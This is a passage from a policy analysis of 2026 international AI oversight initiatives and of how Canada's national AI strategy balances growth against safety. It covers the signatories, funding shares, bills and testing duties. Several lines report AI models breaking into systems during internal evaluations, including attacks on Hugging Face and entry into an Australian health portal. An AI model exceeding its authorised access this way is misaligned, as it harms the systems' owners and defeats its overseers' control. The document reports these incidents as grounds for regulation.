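Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that Norway's government was still working on its own AI safety strategy in October.

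### Who signed the Call

News reports give different numbers of signatories, mostly because they count different things. The Finnish president's list of 21 September has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
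- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Karadeglija also counts 20 countries, and Hindustan Times correctly counts 22 leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries and the Commission, based on the version that the Dutch government released a day later. Either another country had joined overnight or the count of 21 includes Finland twice.

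France is not on the Finnish list, and Stanciuc names it among the absent AI powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. But its absence is poor evidence that it opposed the idea. Later that month, while hosting Pope Leo XIV in Paris, Macron made his own call for an international AI organisation, according to a Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*. He mainly worried that a few companies or states would control the most powerful models.

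Only eight EU member states signed in their own names, and von der Leyen's signature does not count for the others. The list is open to other leaders, so an assessor should recheck it before relying on it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), but his support adds no government to the list.

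None of the 20 countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The signatories can make these companies test their models as a condition of selling in their markets, but they cannot send an inspector to a laboratory in California unless the United States agrees. President Trump told the UN the next day that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI.

The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thought the approach was too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already had, including laws against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives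 with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

Spielkamp is probably right about the delay, and his alternative would suit a government with a light-touch approach because it needs no new AI act. But hacking laws often depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI says that nobody told its models to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor might struggle to convict anyone. A government can enforce existing law while it negotiates a new agreement, so his argument is mainly a reason not to wait for the institution.

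### The Secretary-General's risk framework

Guterres had been asking for common rules since before the Call. On 16 September he told reporters that the countries with the most advanced AI should exchange information and agree on some guardrails, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He said there was no time to properly prepare an AI summit for the General Assembly the following week, but he wanted one later with governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

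The UN Secretary-General made his request more specific on 23 November, when he asked member states at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks, and minimum requirements for independent oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, in Romanian).

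It is unclear whether the overseers would check governments, as the parties to the Council of Europe treaty are supposed to check one another, or check developers directly. Guterres leaned towards holding developers accountable in a speech to the Security Council the same month. He said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear power because governments hold the manufacturers responsible, according to *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* in the Vietnamese outlet An ninh Thủ đô. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug. If Guterres wants the same for AI, each country would need a regulator that can stop a model's release, which is more than the signatories of the Call asked for.

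He may not want to go that far. In the same speech he asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for AI risk in general he asked only for a framework. Governments could satisfy that request with another political declaration.

The timing is also awkward because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The UN Dialogue's last planned meeting, in May 2027, is an obvious place to discuss a draft, and the scientific panel has already published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI.

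### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told Bloomberg that the world needed a "technology stability" body to coordinate governments, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He also raised the idea with other leaders. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Karadeglija reports that when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic measures such as proposed rules for chatbots and said Canada was working "alongside our partners" on regulation.

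The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney once chaired. That board cannot make law. Its members agree on standards for banks and markets, national authorities apply them, and members review one another's progress. If Carney intends the same arrangement for AI, each member would need an authority that could turn the new board's standards into binding rules at home. A country that relied on voluntary guidance could take part in meetings but would have no authority to apply the standards. The new board's membership, powers and budget are still undecided.

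Any standards body must also decide who writes the standards. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, raised this issue in September, when Amodei asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. Gomez said it should not be "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar", and he warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has a commercial interest, but his concern is reasonable because a test that only the richest developers can afford would protect them from competition. Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later, so Gomez apparently did not object to common standards as such.

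### The Paris Call and its critics

About 50 people joined Macron's meeting on 9 November, many of them by video. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories, including ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's research organisation.

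Five of the six states had already signed the Call for Control, so only France was new. Macron's main addition was the companies, though Google and Meta stayed out, as did the American and Chinese governments. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as an endorser, but the other lists do not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The list of participants included no EU officials, according to the German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, although the EU sets AI rules for three of the six states.

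ABC Color gives the fullest account of the promises. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the institutes' network. They will concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. They also promise to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to study a special mechanism for international cooperation on them.

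Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators, and set up ways to shut models down. The governments made two promises that go beyond the Call for Control. The first is to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisal. The second is to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This would protect victims and give companies legal certainty, so an opportunity-led government could easily defend it to investors.

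Critics said within a day or so that the Call would not work. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA also said the text lacked teeth, and adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. Nichols doubts how much the commitments can achieve without the United States and China.

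The French presidency comes closest to a reply when it claims that the Call brings together, for the first time, company commitments to a coordinated international response. This does not address enforcement, and it is slightly overstated because the companies had already made commitments in Seoul in 2024. The missed deadlines that followed Seoul support Martin-Bariteau's view.

The public repository is a better defence. If developers publish their test results in the same format, outsiders can see which company skipped a test or did worse than its rivals, and customers and governments can respond without waiting for a treaty. The repository's weakness is the exception for sensitive results, because the findings governments most need, those about biological weapons or hacking, are the most likely to stay private.

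### The laws that signatories would need

The proposals overlap, so a single law on testing or incident reporting could meet the requirements of several. The table shows what a country would have to put into law if governments carried out the proposals. It leaves out the technology stability board, because nobody has drafted the board's standards.

| Duty | Where it comes from | What domestic law would have to contain | What is undecided |
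|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and independent evaluation | Call for Control; Paris Call; probably the UN framework | Which models the duty covers; when developers must test; who qualifies as an evaluator; what evaluators may see | Level of access; whether a bad result blocks release |
| Incident reports | Call for Control; Paris Call | A definition of a serious incident; a deadline; an authority that receives reports and may share them abroad | Whether near misses count; who tells the affected country |
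| Independent oversight | UN framework | A body with its own powers, staff and budget | Whether it oversees companies, the state or both |
| Verification and thresholds | Call for Control | A duty to report when a model reaches a threshold; access for inspectors | The thresholds; who measures; what states do once they meet |
| Shutdown | Paris Call | A duty to keep a working way to stop a model; rules on who may order its use | Whether governments could give the order |
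| Whistleblower protection | Paris Call | A confidential channel; a ban on reprisals | Whether it covers staff in other countries |
| Liability | Paris Call | Who pays for large-scale harm, including harm abroad | Caps, insurance and the standard of fault |

If legislators copied the Call's phrase "pre-deployment testing" into law unchanged, the law would not cover the OpenAI break-ins, which happened during internal evaluations. A useful law would have to apply earlier, perhaps from when a developer first lets a model act on a connected computer, and cover the security of the test itself.

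Incident reporting is the easiest of these duties for a government to prepare for. Any country can avoid a delay like the one in Australia by naming an office to take reports around the clock, which doesn't require a vote in parliament. Reports are harder to share with other governments because they may contain trade secrets or describe unfixed software flaws.

Other duties are hard to enforce across borders. Norway can open a confidential channel and accept a report from an engineer in San Francisco, but Norwegian law will not stop an American employer from dismissing that engineer. Canada and France can do more because Cohere and Mistral have their headquarters there.

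Thresholds are the hardest item to settle. Governments would have to agree on a test, a threshold score, and who would run the test on models that developers may not intend to release. Because models improve within months, the threshold would also have to be well below the dangerous level, or states would meet only after a model had reached it. "Sufficient access" is also vague. It could mean giving an evaluator only the product that customers use, or letting the evaluator study the model with its safeguards switched off and read the developer's internal records. The second kind reveals far more, but companies have more reason to resist it.

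The Call's signatories want trusted evaluation to reach every region, but no one has said who would pay for it. The existing institutes have too few evaluators for their current work. A wealthy signatory would probably have to fund tests that mainly benefit other countries, and few growth plans include such spending.

National governments would impose any sanctions, at least until an international body had the power to do so. A country where an AI developer is based can fine the company or order it to stop. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, the strongest sanction against a foreign developer is to keep its model out, but the government would then be withholding technology that it urges businesses to adopt in its own national strategy.

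## How to measure the balance between growth and safety in a national plan, with Canada as the example

Testing, incident reports and oversight all need money, staff and legal authority. A government usually first shows whether it means to provide them in its national AI strategy. Canada is a useful case because it signed the Council of Europe convention in February 2025, the Call for Control in September 2026 and the Paris Call that November. On 4 June 2026, the Government of Canada published an opportunity-led strategy, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known by its subtitle, AI for All.

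The test below has six parts. An assessor applies each one to the plan's growth policies and its safety policies, then compares the results.

| Part | Evidence to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | Figures with a starting value and a date | Existing trends may be enough to reach a target; governments sometimes present forecasts as targets |
| Money | New spending on testing, oversight and safety research, as a share of all new spending | Totals mix grants, loans, company shares and money announced earlier |
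| Institutions | A body with staff, a budget and access to models | A testing institute may have no right to see a model |
| Legal powers | Acts in force that let a regulator demand tests, reports or changes | Bills may never pass, or may deal with other harms than the framework does |
| Deadlines | A date and a responsible department for each task | A distant date binds no current minister; an undated task may still move quickly |
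| Named international commitments | Treaties, declarations or networks, each with a matching task at home | Trade and investment deals may appear under a heading about trust |

How much each part matters depends on the duty. A duty to make developers test their models depends mostly on legal powers, whereas participating in the institutes' joint tests depends on money and staff. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on Brazil's plan, lists ethics and regulation, along with research, skills and infrastructure, among the areas that analysts already cover when they monitor such strategies.

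### Why counting words is weak evidence

Word counts are as unreliable for national plans as they were for the G7's statements. In AI for All, a count of "risk" would include a heading about an investment climate that "Rewards Responsible Risk-Taking" and a promise to "de-risk" private investment. It would miss the government's promise to renew funding for AI standards and testing, which doesn't use the word. Even a careful count measures only what a government chose to write about, and a government can write about safety without spending anything on it.

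Published content analyses improve on raw counts because researchers read the passages and sort them by meaning. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts the aims of national strategies into twelve kinds. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90% and the digitalisation of industry in 75%. These figures are mainly useful as a baseline. Almost every government wants to be competitive, so finding that aim in Canada's plan does not show how Canada treats risk. The percentages also cover only whether an aim is present, so a passing sentence counts as much as a billion-dollar fund.

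*Regulating AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring balance. It deals with American states, but the method would also work for countries. The researchers compared the benefits and risks discussed in state policy documents, sector by sector. Benefits for government services, for example, appeared in 30 documents, or 83%, which implies a sample of about 36. The researchers tested the difference across sectors with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one of two paired measurements tends to be larger, and found that the documents covered risks in far less depth than benefits.

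*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) rates African strategies on tone, safety, the depth of their frameworks and emphasis on development. Every country in the sample presented AI as a route to development, from Nigeria, which aims for a trillion-dollar economy, to Mauritania, which has far less digital capacity. Risk generally came second. The safety rating combines ethics, governance and risk management, so a country with good privacy rules could score well without any policy on frontier AI.

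*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), which covers dozens of countries including Canada, has a similar limitation. One of its items is whether a strategy mentions responsible AI development. Canada's does, as do many others, so the item cannot distinguish governments that test models from those that only approve of testing.

### Canada's targets

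AI for All lists eleven outcomes for the country, seven of which have a number or a date. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. By 2031 it hopes for up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption, and up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people. It also expects a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion. The outcome on protecting Canadians from AI risks has neither a number nor a date.

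Safety is harder to measure than adoption, but the government could have promised to test a certain number of frontier models each year, or to warn the public within a set time after a serious incident. It also had the data to set a target for trust, which it calls the "north star" of the strategy. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It set no target for either figure. Meeting a trust target wouldn't prove that AI had become safer, though, because people can come to trust a system that nobody has tested.

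The adoption target is less demanding than it looks. The 12% is Statistics Canada's figure for the year to mid-2025. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the federal budget of November 2026 put the share of firms using AI at 19.2%, up from 6.1% in 2024. If these figures are comparable, adoption has been growing by about 6.5 percentage points a year, and Canada needs only about 5 points a year to reach 60% in 2034. The remaining firms may well be slower to adopt AI, but the government could hit its main target even if its new programmes had no effect.

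The jobs and GDP figures are closer to forecasts. The Logic (2026), a Canadian business news site, describes both as projections and explains that the C$200 billion gain is cumulative by 2031, not annual. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), presents them as targets. An assessor should ask whether they are forecasts or targets, because ministers are more accountable for a missed target than for a wrong forecast, which they can blame on the economy. The 250,000 figure counts only new jobs, and the government gives no estimate of how many existing jobs AI will eliminate.

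### The safety share of the money

The strategy promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). To turn that into a share, an assessor needs the plan's total cost, which the strategy does not state, and outside counts disagree:

- Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) put the spending at more than C$2 billion.
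- BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* has its figure in the title.
- iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) counted C$2.86 billion in new money, or C$6.6 billion with funds that the government had already announced.

Eleven sums in the strategy are not attributed to an earlier budget, and they also add up to C$2.86 billion. One of them is a C$500 million programme at the Business Development Bank of Canada that helps small firms finance AI tools. Without it the total is C$2.36 billion, which may explain BetaKit's lower count. Gowling WLG reports that the government later put the strategy's initial investment at C$2.7 billion in its November budget.

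A much larger sum for safety research followed in September, when Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. AI Minister Evan Solomon had said earlier that safety research "cannot be an afterthought", according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The strategy, however, had praised LawZero without naming an amount.

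If an assessor counts Canada's LawZero money as safety spending, it also belongs in the total. If the total was C$2 billion before this addition, the safety share is (50 + 150) ÷ (2,000 + 150), or 9.3%, with amounts in millions of Canadian dollars. Adding the money only to safety spending gives 10%, which is wrong because the total then omits money counted in the share. The table repeats the calculation for each total.

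| Source of the total | Total before LawZero | Institute's share | Share with LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Government Forum | C$2.0 billion | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| BetaKit | C$2.3 billion | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Budget 2026, via Gowling WLG | C$2.7 billion | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| iPhone in Canada, new money | C$2.86 billion | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| iPhone in Canada, all money | C$6.6 billion | 0.8% | 3.0% |

The shares in the first row are too high because they are calculated from "more than C$2 billion", which is a minimum. Dividing by the budget's total instead gives 1.9% for the institute alone and 7.0% with LawZero, and these are the better figures to quote.

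They still leave out much on both sides. The strategy does not give a cost for its planned certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, its work on AI standards or its public supercomputer. The budget also proposes C$176.3 million over five years for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and it highlights an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere shares. On 3 December, Solomon announced another C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

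Adding all of these priced items to the budget's total brings the safety share to about 8%, close to the earlier 7%. But nearly half of the safety money would now go to a commission for online services and privacy. The Cohere investment also differs from the other spending because the government receives shares that it could later sell.

The largest omission is a new tax deduction for business investment. Solomon said it would cost about C$8.5 billion a year, according to Imprint's *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI* (2026), an interview in a student newspaper. Each year of the deduction would therefore cost about three times as much as the whole strategy. Firms can use it for much besides AI, so an assessor should not add all of it to the growth side. But leaving it out entirely understates how much Canada spends to encourage investment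 in technology.

The LawZero money may or may not count as safety spending, depending on whether it is classified by what it funds or by how the government justified it. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that could monitor other companies' AI agents. It will spend the money on researchers and on computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), Solomon defended the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly mentioned good jobs.

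The research might make AI much safer in the long run, so it belongs in any measure of how seriously Canada takes the problem. But the announced work does not include testing models for the government or receiving incident reports. The relevant funding for such duties is the institute's C$50 million, the same amount the strategy provides for a programme that helps creative workers use AI.

### Institutions and legal powers

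The strategy does not state how many years the C$50 million has to last. Over five years it would be C$10 million a year. Britain started with £100 million, well over twice Canada's whole sum. The Canadian institute is supposed to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models", but the government did not promise it a right to examine any model. Officials will "proactively work with" frontier companies, so the institute depends on the companies' goodwill.

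An institute without legal powers can still help its partners. In July 2025 Canada's AI safety institute pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a C$29 million research programme led by its British counterpart, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The project offers researchers computing time and grants of up to C$1.8 million to study how to keep advanced systems under human oversight (Government of Canada, 2025). The institutes' network needs this kind of cooperation, and the pledge required no new law.

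The government is doing more to establish its institution for AI adoption than its AI Safety Institute. The November budget confirms a new federal organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, to lead the use of AI in the public service, and proposes about C$1 billion over five years for major federal IT projects. The government also plans an act of parliament to set out how the organisation will work, but the strategy contains no such plan for the AI Safety Institute.

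Canada's general AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed before parliament finished considering it. Gowling WLG notes that the budget includes no proposal for a successor. The government instead introduced two narrower bills in June 2026.

Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would cover social media and AI chatbots. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risks of harmful content, label synthetic material and give users an easy way to report problems. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that two safety advocates welcomed the bill as a good first step. One, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, thought its effect would depend heavily on details still to come. The other, computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, wanted more action on chatbots that flatter their users. Bill C-36 would strengthen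 privacy, particularly for children, and require companies to be more open about how automated systems use personal information.

Neither bill was law by mid-November. Gowling WLG described both as proposals on 10 November. Osler's *Legislative Update Report No. 2026-22* (2026), which runs to 18 November, lists only one federal royal assent (the final step in making a law), for a bill on fuel costs. An assessor should therefore record Canada's legal powers over AI as pending and check again when parliament votes.

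Even if both bills pass, they will do little to regulate frontier AI before its release. A model that a company uses only in its own tests, like the one that entered the Australian health portal, would probably fall outside a law on chatbot services. The new commission could still help Canada meet the Council of Europe convention's requirement for an oversight body. It would receive C$29.3 million a year after its first five years, a more secure budget than the institute's. Its remit would have to grow before it could oversee the developers of the most capable models.

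### Deadlines, critics and the government's answer

On launch day, Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, contrasted the strategy's specific growth goals with its lack of detail on how the government would protect people. BetaKit found little in it about privacy or how the government would regulate the sector.

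The critics were right about the text. The supercomputer is due by 2031, and partnerships with private companies have proposed 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, but none of the key actions under safety has a date. Even the Department of Finance's study of tax incentives for reinvesting gains from technology companies had a deadline, Budget 2026. That budget contained a new capital gains exemption and rollover measures for investments in small businesses, so the deadline seems to have worked.

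But the government acted quickly on some of its undated promises about online harms and safety research. It introduced the chatbot bill six days after the launch and announced the LawZero money in September. The criticism holds up better for frontier AI, where the government has promised evaluations but has not published a schedule or a bill to make developers cooperate.

The government answers the charge of neglect by saying that trust is its first principle. In the strategy, it describes safety as "the most fundamental form of trust" and argues that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. The Prime Minister's Office lists building trust ahead of opportunity and sovereignty. In October, Solomon summed up the plan as trust, talent, compute, capital and customers. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) reports that a month later Solomon called safety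 the government's "number one priority" and mentioned children, privacy and data.

This answer has some merit, since distrust probably puts off some users. But the strategy's evidence suggests that businesses are holding back for a different reason. Of the firms that have not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. If most firms doubt that AI is useful, better safety will not persuade many of them to buy it, and the economic case for spending on safety is weaker than the government suggests.

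The argument from trust also favours safety measures that address harms customers can see. Customers worry about harms they encounter themselves, such as deepfakes, leaks of personal data and chatbots that harm children. They rarely hear about a developer's failed security test unless a public incident follows. A government that pursues safety to increase adoption will therefore tend to protect consumers first and oversee frontier developers later, if at all. Canada's two bills fit that pattern. Consumer protection is worthwhile, but it does not provide the testing and oversight that most recent risk frameworks focus on.

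Listing trust first is also weak evidence that a plan prioritises safety, because the heading covers more than safety. Under "build trust", the Prime Minister's Office includes attracting foreign investment, showcasing Canadian talent and opening new markets for Canadian firms. An assessor who counted everything under that heading as safety policy would be counting export promotion too.

### Does the Call for Control have a counterpart in the plan?

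Canada published its strategy more than three months before it signed the Call for Control, so nobody could have written the strategy to match the Call. Even so, the strategy contains measures that partly match several of the Call's demands.

| What the signatories want | Closest item in Canada's strategy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute, partly for evaluating models | A duty on developers and a right of access |
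| Reports of serious incidents | A remark that monitoring and reporting incidents helps people make informed choices | An office to receive reports, a deadline and a legal duty |
| Common standards | Money for the Standards Council of Canada; shared evaluation standards with Germany | An amount, a date and specific rules for frontier AI |
| Trusted evaluation in every region | Work with Australia's AI safety institute on evaluation | Support for countries without an institute |
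| An international institution | None | A proposal, which came only after the strategy |

The most concrete international item is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026. The partners intend to take similar approaches to safety and agree on benchmarks for evaluating AI, which could help with common standards, but most of the alliance's work concerns shared infrastructure, investment and procurement. The government also counts 20 economic and defence partnerships from the past year, 11 of which include cooperation on AI. The strategy does not mention the Council of Europe convention, although Canada had signed it 16 months earlier.

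The government's actions after signing the Call are better evidence of how it understood the commitment. The budget, which came six weeks later on 5 November, proposes C$6.2 million over four years for Canada's continued participation in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum, and a plan to explore Carney's technology stability board. The board would assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control, according to BetaKit's *What’s in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026). Gowling WLG's account of the budget lists no bill that would require testing or incident reports from frontier developers.

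On 3 December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, Solomon called the board more urgent. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an export control system. When reporters asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

Canada can close the gaps at home without waiting for them. Parliament could require developers that sell models in Canada to give the institute access and to report serious incidents, and the government could pay for more testers. Canada would not have to give up its targets for adoption or jobs, although a foreign developer might respond by keeping a model out of the Canadian market.

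## Which growth policies conflict with risk duties and which do not

Canada pursues growth mainly through loans, training and investment, which leave it free to regulate. Some governments also make promises to AI developers, which are harder to combine with mandatory testing. An assessor can tell the two kinds of measure apart by asking what each would stop officials from doing.

### Training, grants and public computing

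Workforce training rarely conflicts with risk duties. A government that pays for AI courses can still require developers to test their models, and the two policies compete only for money and staff. There is also decent evidence for training as a growth measure. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied firms in 15 EU countries and 24 industries between 2021 and 2025, and found more AI use where industries had invested in computing skills and good management. There is demand for training too. In Ireland, 63% of workers use AI at work, but only 40% say they have had enough training or guidance, according to Goron, in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. If some courses taught people how to evaluate models, they would also ease the shortage of testers at the AI safety institutes.

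Adoption grants are equally harmless as long as the government does not tie itself to one product. If a small firm can spend its grant on any AI tool, the regulator can still keep an unsafe model off the market. The government could even limit the grants to tools whose developers have allowed an independent evaluation. If thousands of subsidised firms later depend on the same model, ministers will be reluctant to suspend it. An assessor should note this political pressure, although it is not a conflict between policies.

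Public computing can serve either purpose, because the same machines can train models or test them. Some people want governments to use it to develop models themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool their computing power to build frontier models. Thaulow and Gulla, in *Norway Shouldn’t Just Test AI Models*, want Norway to develop models specialised for its own industries. A state that built a frontier model would have to test it as any other developer would, which would add to the project's cost but not prevent it.

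### Refusing new law, banning local rules and promising fast release

A government can promise not to pass AI laws if its international commitments only involve sharing evidence and continuing talks. The promise becomes a problem if the government also endorses mandatory testing, because officials then need the legal power to require tests. The assessor should check whether an existing law provides this power. Consumer and privacy laws mostly help after a product is released, which is too late to require testing beforehand. If no other law provides the power, the government cannot keep both its promise to developers and its promise to other governments.

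The United Arab Emirates may face this choice. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits the country's high AI use partly to "regulatory pragmatism", including guidelines based on principles. Yet the country signed the Call for Control.

Refusing to legislate also weakens company employees who work on safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found that these employees often win budgets by pointing to regulation, including laws not yet in effect. They lose that argument if a government rules out new laws.

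Some national governments want to stop states, provinces or cities from making their own AI rules. Such a ban can be a reasonable growth policy, because companies dislike following many different laws. Whether it conflicts with a testing duty depends on the national law. If that law already requires testing, the ban only removes duplicate rules. If there is no national law, the ban blocks the only legislatures that might have created the duty and leaves the country further from keeping its international promise. An assessor should therefore check whether the ban or the national law comes first, since a government may ban local rules at once and promise a national law later.

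Policies that promote fast release need the most careful reading. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing or deploying it, and must take corrective action if the risks are unacceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A guarantee that a model can go on sale by a certain date would contradict that rule, because evaluators might still be testing the model or have found a serious problem.

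A promise that officials will answer within 30 days does not in itself conflict with risk duties, because officials can still say no. It conflicts only if the law treats silence as approval and the testing body has too few staff to finish on time. Similarly, regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision while some rules are relaxed, conflict with risk duties only if testing is one of the relaxed rules.

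### Whether safety builds the trust that adoption needs

Governments often defend safety spending as a way to get people to use AI. According to a UK government policy paper, governments and AI companies named public trust as a shared objective when they agreed in 2023 to test new models together. Canada's ministers make a similar case today. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding examined 363 OECD documents and found that the organisation also treats trust as a foundation for adoption.

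The technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox compares AI with aviation in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that constant testing and review made flying the safest way to travel, and that strict standards helped the industry advance. Her example shows that an industry can grow under strict rules. It is weaker evidence that AI needs such rules to grow, because many people already use AI without trusting it.

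The best evidence for that reply comes from the KPMG and University of Melbourne study that Canada cites in its strategy. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people worldwide. Two thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it (The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). About 66% also relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In Australia, half of those surveyed used AI regularly and 36% were willing to trust it (HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*).

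Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence on whether trust increases AI use, partly because researchers measure use in different ways. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI from anonymised data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. It ranked the United Arab Emirates first at the end of 2025, with 64%, and the United States 24th, with 28.3%. It also cites a poll in which 67% of people in the Emirates trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Data from Western Europe weaken the apparent link between trust and use, because trust there also averaged 32% but use differed widely, with 46.4% in Norway and 28.6% in Germany.

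Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands are an even harder case. In the KPMG survey they were among the lowest for both acceptance and adoption of AI, which fits the argument. But in Microsoft's data all three ranked in the top 11 for use, well ahead of the United States. The two sources' estimates of overall use differ so much (66% of respondents in the KPMG survey, about 16% of people worldwide in Microsoft's data) that an assessor should not mix them.

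Firms may respond to safety policy more than consumers do. Cette and colleagues used a Eurostat survey that asks companies why they do not use AI. Close to 20% named problems such as missing expertise, poor data or no obvious use for AI, close to 10% named legal, ethical or privacy concerns, and about 4% named cost. By 2025 legal uncertainty and data privacy had become the second most common concerns, though their statistical link with adoption had weakened.

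So the trust argument is partly true for perhaps one firm in ten. Clear rules on liability and data would probably help these firms more than testing whether a model can assist with biological weapons. A government that wants to justify frontier testing is better off defending it as protection against harm than as a way to sell more AI.

### What regulation has done to adoption and investment

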